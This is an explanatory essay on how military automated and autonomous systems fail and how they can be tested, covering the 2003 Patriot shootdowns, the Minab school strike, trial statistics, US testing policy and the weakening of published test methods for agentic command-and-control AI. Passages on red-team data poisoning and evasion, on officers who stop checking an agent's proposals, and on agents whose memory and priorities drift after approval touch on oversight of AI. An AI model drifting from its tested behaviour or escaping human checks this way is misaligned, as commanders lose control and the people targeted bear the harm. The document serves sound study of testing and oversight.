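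On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

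In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile on the screens. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor then turned on its own seeker to search for the false missile and found White's plane. Brookings cites a third version, from CNA, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking the other information available.

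These accounts disagree about who decided to fire. The surviving data may not be good enough to settle the question, because the battalion's electronic recorders weren't working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11.

The false missile probably came from interference between radars. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. An engineer could have examined each radar separately and found nothing wrong. The second battery's report also did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could affect both.

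People close to the batteries had anticipated the problem. Robert Riggs, who was embedded with the battalion before the invasion, repeatedly saw false missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the control centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document later showed that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Pilots were worried too. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

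Ordinary testing might well have missed the fault. Soldiers told Riggs they had never seen ghost missiles before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them. To reveal the fault, a trial would have needed several batteries close together with friendly aircraft overhead. The build-up in Kuwait provided those conditions, but the warnings did not reach everyone who needed them.

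According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 in White's formation turn into a missile on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire to examine the data. The next day, the sources said, the battery that had fired at White saw fifteen missiles at once and fired at none of them, because its officers no longer trusted the system.

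If these sources are right, the false tracks recurred often enough for soldiers to learn to discount them without new software. That fits the argument that systematic errors are easier to handle once people know about them. But if one of the fifteen missiles had been real, the crew's new distrust could have been fatal.

### Why people supervise automation badly

A later Army commander described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to do this reliably. Attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and a long run of correct decisions by the machine makes checking seem unnecessary. When something goes wrong, the operators first have to work out what is happening, and they may have little recent practice at making decisions themselves.

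The Army made this harder by using the automatic mode in the wrong surroundings. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded skies where identification was much harder. The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode, but the mode's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed minds. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control.

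Eleven years before the accidents, Hawley had warned of trouble in a 1992 paper that reviewed research on people and automation. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley himself writes that his field is very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make with a given system, but very weak at predicting when they will happen or how many there will be. He is describing his own successful forecast, and he doesn't say how many similar warnings proved wrong.

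The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and required them to fire at aircraft only in manual mode. But Brookings reports that seventeen years after the Tornado was shot down, crews still typically used automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, the threat the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. Hawley says similar incidents kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

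The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile, after months of missile attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The large number of friendly aircraft made accidents much more likely. In 30 days, Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns.

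The same numbers show how a low error rate can still mean that many of a weapon's shots hit the wrong target. If F is the number of friendly flights, q the chance of firing at any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles, all of which the batteries engage, then

share of engagements against friends = Fq ÷ (Fq + M)

Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights make q about 1 in 20,500. The share is therefore 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 2 ÷ 902, or 0.2%. (In reality, many flights never came near a Patriot, so q is only a rough average.)

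The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the computer makes more sense. The war in Iraq was a distribution shift that planners could have predicted, because the coalition knew roughly how many aircraft it was sending. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to that war, and recommended giving operators more control.

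### A date line, a stock market and a fleet of boats

The F-22s whose computers failed at the international date line are a simpler case. Scharre classifies the failure as an unexpected interaction between the software and its environment. But the retired Air Force general whose account he cites blamed a mistake in a couple of lines of code, which would make it a bug in one part. A simulated crossing would probably have exposed the mistake.

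The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 arose much more clearly from an interaction. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. In September, staff at the two main American market regulators reported that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster.

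As with the booksellers' prices, whether the sales grew or shrank depended on other people's programs. Ignoring all other trading, the sales would grow if each contract the program sold changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute (1 ÷ 0.09).

Testing the selling program on records of past trading would not have revealed this feedback, because old records don't change in response to new sales. A simulation with realistic high-speed traders might have revealed it. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall. People still disagreed about the causes after the regulators' report, and prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

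The last of these cases happened in May 2025, when more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Anduril's Lattice software failed in a US Navy trial off California, according to a Wall Street Journal report that November. The boats lay idle in the water, a hazard to other vessels. Anduril responded that trials are meant to find failures.

That is a good answer if the engineers find the cause and correct it. So many boats failing in one trial suggests that the failures shared a cause. Testing one boat might have been enough to find a bug in the shared software, but a problem with the way the boats exchanged data could only have been found by testing them as a group. Either way, the Navy learned about the problem in a trial rather than in battle, and no sailors died.

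### Complexity or procurement

Perrow's theory of normal accidents attributes failures like these to complexity and tight coupling. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines an earlier cause, the way armed forces buy and develop software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and its users test it only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

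Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, developers don't learn how soldiers will use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to fix them. Hawley recalled that the controls on an early Patriot display were so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the display, so soldiers had to use it.

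The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Complexity | Software development |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off an accident | A combination of events that nobody expected | A problem that users knew about or could have pointed out |
| When people make the decisive choices | During design and operation | When they write contracts and requirements, often years earlier |
| What should reduce accidents most | Simpler systems with more time to intervene | Earlier and more frequent testing by users |

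Ding's explanation fits the Tornado shootdown fairly well, since the Army already knew about the identification problems. But the battery was also missing communications equipment, and better software development would not have fixed that.

Ding concedes that the ghost tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown fit the theory of complexity better, because developers would have had difficulty discovering them. But Riggs's reporting shows that soldiers had seen them for weeks, so a crew in Kuwait could predict a fault that might still surprise the developers. The commanders' use of standby mode supports the theory more strongly, because they added it as a precaution after one accident and it helped to cause the next.

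Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also criticises the waterfall method for postponing most serious evaluation until the design is nearly fixed. Even if some surprises are unavoidable, early users can find many others, and can insist on a design that gives the crew more than a minute to respond.

Ding argues that developing software in short cycles, with regular feedback from users, works better, and cites the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which developed its tools this way. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one short mission. The program also still failed, and its users had hours to cope with the failure, which a Patriot crew facing an apparent missile does not have.

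A stronger test would compare accident rates across many projects that used each method. Most of the accidents Ding studied involved waterfall development, but that proves little if most American weapons of the time came from the same process.

### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. In mid-October the Pentagon's report on the strike was almost complete, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The best available account is a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises it.

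The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the military area. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst's notes went into a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

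People then failed to catch the error. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Palantir's Maven software, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped staff do work in minutes that had once taken hours. Some expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

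On the evidence so far, the strike resulted from old data and from people who relied on software for a check it wasn't doing. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

The 2019 notes show that somebody could have foreseen the mistake. The military could have tested for it by planting outdated entries in a practice database and checking whether the staff and the software together caught them. Testing Maven with accurate data would not have exposed it. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

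### What accident records leave out

These cases can show how accidents happen, but they are poor evidence of how often. Investigators write long reports when a Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft, but there may be no record when a crew sees a false missile, waits ten seconds and watches it disappear. Without a count of such episodes, nobody can calculate how often operators caught the machine's mistakes.

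Even the unusually good figures from Iraq leave a wide range of possible accident rates. If the shootdowns were independent, two in 41,000 flights gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The real uncertainty is larger, because both accidents involved the same kind of weapon in the same war, and the next war may have a different mix of missiles and aircraft.

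Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a case. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the board thought there was enough information to abort the attack after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. Evidence that looks decisive after an accident may have been one of many signals the crew had to interpret in seconds.

Ding argues that military investigation boards tend to avoid examining how a system was designed, partly because their members don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. The official record may therefore underrepresent contractors' mistakes and overrepresent operators' mistakes. The public knows about the near miss in the Kuwait control centre largely because a television crew happened to be there.

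## What testing before deployment can show

Testers can find an error only if they recreate the conditions that cause it, so they have to choose which conditions to recreate, how realistically and how often. Soldiers who ran Patriot batteries, for example, never saw false missiles in training because Raytheon's training system could not produce them. Test results are easiest to interpret when a weapon's software stays fixed in service, because soldiers then use the same version that the testers examined.

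### From operating conditions to a decision

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that hunts tanks by itself. Before the first test, officials should write down its operating conditions: the places, weather, targets, enemy actions and mission lengths it has to handle. They should also list the failures they won't tolerate, such as attacking a bus, and say how rare each one has to be. This can expose mistakes in the plan. For example, if nobody has said what the drone should do about a tank parked outside a hospital, the engineers will have to guess. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test.

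Testers then examine the parts separately. They can show the recogniser thousands of labelled images and find its own errors, such as confusing buses with tanks. The main danger is that the developers have already tuned the recogniser to the test images. To prevent this, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions, requires separate test data that the developers never see. These data must include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. Images of tanks on tarmac and lorries in mud would have exposed the recogniser that relied on the ground in the image.

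A weapon can perform badly even if each of its parts works well on its own. CNAS (2025) notes that a module's technical measures may not correspond directly to how well the system performs in operations. For example, engineers may have to compress a recogniser to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes from the original.

Simulation lets testers test the parts together in situations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. They can jam the drone's navigation over a crowded market, or have the drone cross the international date line. This can reveal errors caused by interactions between the parts, or between the software and its surroundings, if the simulator reproduces those interactions.

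Tests of the real weapon with real crews can reveal misleading displays, misunderstood orders and misplaced trust. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out that many designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this. People can also overrule a machine that is right. Helmer and colleagues give the example of a system with 95% reliable AI that does worse in practice than one with 90% reliable AI, because its users have more trouble making up for the AI's failures.

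Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the crew of the 95% system catches only 20% of the system's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. Together they are right 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 94.1% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. Suppose the crew of the 90% system catches 80% of the system's errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. Together they are right 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 97.1% of the time. The second team makes about half as many mistakes as the first, even though its machine would have scored lower in a test of the machines alone.

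A hostile team then attacks the system, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. The Department of Defense manual requires such tests to include data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers use to train or check the system) and evasion (deceiving the finished system). A hostile team is good at finding regular errors that an enemy could exploit. If it finds none, the army has learned only that this team could not fool the system in the time available.

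Finally, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. One method in the guidebook is the assurance case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptable for a particular use, evidence for that claim, and an argument linking the two. The claim might be that the drone is acceptable for attacking tanks in open country, in daylight, for up to an hour. The argument must then include reasons to believe that the test range resembles the place where the army will use the drone. Giving those reasons is often harder than showing that the drone did well on the range.

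### How many trials

If a drone fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, it will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once this probability is 5% or less. That requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
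| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below a small value p, testers need roughly 3 ÷ p trials without an error. An army could stage the 299 live trials needed for a rate of 1%, but the 29,956 needed for 0.01% would strain any budget. A rate of one in a million would require about three million trials, so no programme of live flights could have ruled it out, yet that rate might have been enough to cause the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

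A test that allows no failures also rejects many good weapons. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the first row, will still fail at least once in 299 trials 78% of the time. Testers can allow one failure if they increase the number of trials to 473. But they can't keep repeating the test until the drone passes. If engineers submit twenty successive versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass all 299 trials by luck.

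The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers fly 30 sorties and stage ten attacks on each. If light and dust determine whether the drone makes an error, and they stay the same throughout each sortie, the 300 attacks amount to only about 30 independent trials. If the drone makes no errors, the testers can rule out only error rates above about 10%.

It takes even more trials to show that a machine is better than a soldier. If the two have error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials that each needs is about

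n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a machine that errs 0.5% of the time and soldiers who err 1% of the time, the formula gives about 4,700 trials for each. A typical result would be 24 errors by the machine and 47 by the soldiers.

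A machine can finish 4,700 image trials in minutes, but Helmer and colleagues say that most tests can at best recruit tens of people. Forty soldiers would each have to judge about 120 scenes. Their answers would not be fully independent either, because a careless soldier is careless in scene after scene. If any two errors by the same soldier have a correlation of just 0.05, the 4,800 answers contain about as much information as 4,800 ÷ (1 + 119 × 0.05), or 690, independent ones. (The same factor made the daily total so variable for 200 drones with a shared flaw.)

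### What simulated trials assume

Simulation is the obvious way to test a drone on a large number of missions. If the drone completes three million simulated missions without a wrong attack, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of wrong attacks in the simulator is below one per million missions. To apply that figure to a war, they have to assume that the simulator includes everything that could cause a wrong attack, about as often as it would occur in the war.

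Suppose the simulator leaves out smoke, but one mission in 200 in the real war involves it, and the drone then attacks a wrong target half the time. The drone's real failure rate is at least 1 in 400, which is 2,500 times the rate the simulation seemed to rule out. More simulated missions would not reveal the problem. Live missions might, but if smoke were as common in testing as in the war, 300 live missions would have only a 53% chance of including one such failure.

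The number of live trials therefore limits what testers can learn about anything missing from the simulator. To address this, the manual requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents both the system and its environment. It also tells them to combine simulated elements with live equipment, for example by showing a real drone computer-generated vehicles. According to Helmer and colleagues, nobody can yet simulate teams of people and machines in a validated way, so testers can run a million simulated trials of the recogniser but not of the crew that supervises it.

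### Twenty conditions in eight runs

Testers also have to decide which combinations of conditions to try. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as dust, low sun, jamming and a burnt-out tank nearby, have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. But many failures depend on only one or two particular conditions, and eight well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of settings.

In the first run, all the conditions are absent. Each condition is present in four of the other seven runs, and no two conditions have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, which is enough for twenty conditions. Any two conditions are present together in at least one run, because four plus four is more than seven. Each is also present at least once without the other, because their sets of four runs differ. The first run covers the case in which both are absent.

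Three of the twenty conditions might look like this:

| Run | Dust | Low sun | Burnt-out tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | absent | absent |
| 2 | present | present | absent |
| 3 | present | present | absent |
| 4 | present | absent | present |
| 5 | present | absent | present |
| 6 | absent | present | present |
| 7 | absent | present | absent |
| 8 | absent | absent | present |

In these eight runs, any two of dust, a low sun and a burnt-out tank appear together at least once, but all three never do. If the drone attacks a wrong target only when all three are present, the runs will miss the error. Testers can design a larger set that includes every combination of three settings, but it might still miss a failure that occurs only when four settings combine.

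Running each combination only once also reveals little about how often errors occur. A recogniser that misidentifies 36% of dusty scenes would make no errors in its four dusty runs 17% of the time (0.64⁴). Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more in each of the eight combinations, with 95% confidence, would take 299 error-free runs of each. That is 2,392 trials, which would still cover only eight of the million combinations.

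The method covers only the conditions on the list. It also treats each condition as either present or absent, although a lot of dust may be disastrous where a little is harmless. Under the manual, testers should measure how well their data match the combinations found in the real environment, but this check is useful only if someone knows what that environment will be.

### Results for conditions nobody tested

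A commander who knows a drone's error rate in dust can predict how the drone will perform in heavier dust, but not how it will perform when it encounters something the tests never covered.

Let u be the share of missions that take place in conditions unlike any in the tests, and p the highest error rate that the tests allow for the rest. Without further knowledge about the new conditions, the most that testers can promise is

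overall error rate ≤ (1 − u) × p + u

If p is 0.1% and 2% of missions are in untested conditions, the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%. Making p smaller with thousands more trials would hardly lower that maximum. The army would do better to test the drone in more kinds of conditions, or to keep it out of places the tests didn't cover. An enemy will try to create conditions in which nobody has tested the drone.

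This bound assumes that the drone always fails in new conditions, which is usually too pessimistic, especially for software with a few fixed rules. But the guidebook warns that with "black box" components, such as trained recognisers, performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

### What the United States requires

On paper, American policy follows much of this sequence. The directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the original 2012 directive already called for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. The Department of Defense also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments,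 targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, since a test result can become useless even if the weapon stays the same.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, but the update was apparently still overdue in early December. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar, who assessed the evidence on the Zaporizhzhia drone, and Matt Mande argue that the revised directive should count software as an autonomous weapon if it chooses targets for other weapons. Otherwise, they say, the rules for assurance and accountability would cover the drone but not the software that chooses its targets.

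The testing guidance has similar gaps. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The September 2025 guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. An advisory system built on a language model would therefore fall outside both. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more generally, and the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets procedures for cyber tests during development. Only the manuals are binding.

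### The lawyers' review

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target.

The legal review of a rifle mostly concerns how straight it shoots. For a drone that picks its own targets, lawyers also need to know how often it confuses civilians with soldiers, and in which conditions, so their review depends on the quality of the tests. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews. It also doesn't set a maximum error rate or prescribe any tests, so two countries could examine the same drone, reach opposite conclusions and both say that they had complied.

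The Pentagon is trying to speed up these reviews for counter-drone weapons. Under a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A corrected version followed in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to read a complete test report, but not to order new tests if the report has a gap, so the limit is reasonable only if lawyers can refuse to let the ten days begin until the report is complete.

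The memorandum also directs officials to reuse test results from other parts of the military that face the same threat, and forbids repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids pointless duplication, but two bases can face the same enemy drone in very different surroundings. Good test results over an empty desert range do not show that a weapon can tell drones from police helicopters near a city.

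### How far practice follows the rules

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice, including whether weapons are passing, failing or avoiding it. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Officials can also waive most of it when there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon told reporters little about reviews under the updated directive.

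There is much better evidence about the Pentagon's independent testing office, which wrote the 2024 manual. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of a reorganisation that Hegseth ordered in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) questions whether the office's authority over staffing is still sufficient for the oversight that Congress expects. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the audit's main figures:

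| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, later 45 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the reorganisation also closed the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons. Its staff told the auditors that the armed forces could use such tracks to avoid legally required tests. The auditors found a greater risk of undocumented faults reaching the troops, but did not identify a weapon in which this had happened.

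Hegseth defends faster buying as a way to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is partly right, because a weapon still in testing can't protect anybody. But if an untested drone attacks the wrong vehicle, the acquisition risk has become an operational risk to the people in that vehicle.

The public can also see less of the test results than before. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The Pentagon said that enemies could use AI to piece together the weaknesses of American weapons from these reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the law requires the office to publish them. The Pentagon's worry is real, but secrecy also keeps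 independent experts from checking whether the tests were any good.

A Senate defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the missing count of false alarms that crews catch in time. The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The House version was less specific, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

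The Pentagon is giving more of the testing to the organisations that will use the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one task force in the planned Autonomous Warfare Command will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Users are well placed to notice a confusing display early, as Ding recommends, but they may also be under pressure to approve a weapon they have been promised. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Combat is the most realistic test, but it reveals a wrong attack only after the attack has harmed someone, and sometimes not even then, as with the quadcopters near Bakhmut.

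### A fair comparison of soldiers and machines

None of these tests would settle whether machines' mistakes are more predictable than soldiers', because they don't put soldiers and machines through the same scenarios or collect forecasts of the results. An army could run an experiment that does both.

The organisers would first write several hundred scenarios, including some with no enemy, and decide what would count as a wrong attack or a missed target in each. They would keep the scenarios secret from the developers and the soldiers. Each machine and each crew would use its normal sensors and procedures, because the army wants to compare the systems it would deploy. In a smaller test, machines and crews would judge the same images, to show how much of any difference between them came from the sensors.

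Before the main test, forecasters would see the results of a practice round. They would then read a description of each new scenario, including the weather and the crew's hours of sleep, and estimate the probabilities that the machine and the crew would err. The organisers would calculate the percentage by which the forecasters improved on the Brier score of somebody who knows only the average error rate, as in the dust example. This measure doesn't reward a system merely for making few mistakes, so the organisers would also have to report the error rates.

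The outcome could depend on how much the forecasters are allowed to learn beforehand. If they see 200 practice results for the machine and 200 for the crews, the experiment measures whose errors have the clearer pattern. Supporters of the machine could fairly object that this ignores a major advantage of machines, that they are cheap to test. A second group of forecasters should therefore get equal budgets for testing the machine and the crews, instead of equal numbers of results. They might buy a million simulated trials of the machine but only a few hundred trials of crews. The forecasters should also include officers who see only the kind of summary a commander would get, since a pattern that only the developer can see won't help in the field.

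In a second round, the organisers would move the scenarios to an unfamiliar region. In a third, a hostile team that had studied the earlier results would try to cause errors. Suppose the improvement for the machine is 30% in the first round and close to zero in the other two, while for the crews it is 10% in all three. Supporters would then be right about familiar conditions, and critics would be right about new ones. If the improvement were larger for the machine in all three rounds, critics would have to base their argument on interactions between many machines and on disasters too rare to appear in the experiment.

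The organisers could look for shared failures by putting twenty copies of the machine and twenty crews in the same situation, each in a slightly different position. The forecasters would predict how many machines and how many crews would make a mistake.

Testing in hard scenarios would require fewer trials. If the machine errs in 5% of these scenarios and the crews in 10%, about 430 independent trials of each are enough to detect the difference, instead of 4,700. But error rates in hard scenarios are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, and a few hundred scenarios are too few to measure the rate of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 missions.

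The crews would also know that nobody was going to die. The organisers could keep them awake for a day and give them a minute to decide, but they couldn't reproduce the fear of a real attack or the anger after a friend's death. The soldiers would probably look better in the test than they would in combat, and the test wouldn't show whether emotion makes soldiers harder to predict, as supporters claim.

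The 2024 American testing manual already directs testers to evaluate how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to perform. Testers could also ask those users to write down their predictions before each trial, and then have a crew without the machine attempt the same task.

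## Testing systems that adapt, plan or work in groups

An AI agent that advises a headquarters can change after it is tested, even if nobody installs new software. It may store last week's reports, start using another database and hand work to other agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established test methods work for such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK or NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. From the practices, they inferred what testers assume about the systems they test.

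### Eight assumptions

They found eight assumptions, and agentic systems weaken all of them.

| What testers usually assume | Why it may fail for an agentic system |
|---|---|
| They can set bounds on what the system might do | It makes up its plans as it goes along |
| They can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections are fixed | It can gain databases, tools and other agents after approval |
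| Repeated trials sample the same process | Each step depends on the one before, so small differences build up |
| Old evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without an update |
| Its goal stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| The parts are a guide to the whole | Agents write their own messages to one another, and these vary |
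| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to follow |

Testers can't try every recommendation an agent might make, so they group similar ones and test one from each group. In an invented scenario, an agent proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other takes away the unit that protects the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both changes reassign a unit, so testers could put them in the same group and test only the first.

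Another imaginary agent keeps track of what is happening around a group of warships. It decides where its picture has gaps and which radars, aircraft and sonars to use to fill them. If testers jam one radar to see how the agent performs, it may switch to other sources, and the testers can't tell how much of the result came from the jamming and how much from the new sources. The agent also carries its picture from one watch to the next, so an officer coming on duty inherits its guesses along with its observations, with nothing to show which are which. By then the agent is not quite the system that passed the tests, but its software hasn't changed, so the usual rules don't require a retest.

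An agent that coordinates several levels of command may suddenly rank one task above another, and its output looks the same whether it read new intelligence correctly or misunderstood what the commander wants. In a planning system, separate agents might plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan can be sound on its own, but the three may assume different positions and timetables for the same troops. Testing each agent alone can't reveal that fault because it doesn't exist until somebody combines the plans.

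Supervision can fail without anyone noticing. If officers approve almost everything an agent proposes, the proposals may be good, or the officers may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues propose recording each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also include proposals they know are bad. Officers who approve 18 out of 20 bad proposals aren't providing much of a check, even if their other approvals look sensible.

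An army could restore several of the assumptions by clearing the agent's memory after every watch, keeping its list of databases fixed and preventing it from reordering priorities. But the navy in the example wants an agent that remembers, because the relieving officer needs a current picture. The features that make agents hard to test often make them useful too, so an army has to decide how much usefulness to give up for better test evidence.

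Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They inferred the difficulties from how agentic systems and test methods work, and most of the research they drew on predates the deployment of such agents. They used only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may have unwritten methods. They left remedies for poor supervision to later research. The study is good evidence that published methods can't support sweeping assurances about agentic systems, but it doesn't show how often such systems fail.

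### Smaller claims

Suppose an army buys a planning agent that produced good plans in 300 exercises. In the agent's assurance case, those exercises are the evidence for the claim that it is acceptable for use in any headquarters. The argument linking the evidence to the claim depends on the agent behaving in a headquarters as it did in the exercises, and after three months of accumulated memory it may not. Richard and colleagues think this linking argument is the weak point of assurance cases for agentic systems. An army can satisfy every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave in the field as it did in testing.

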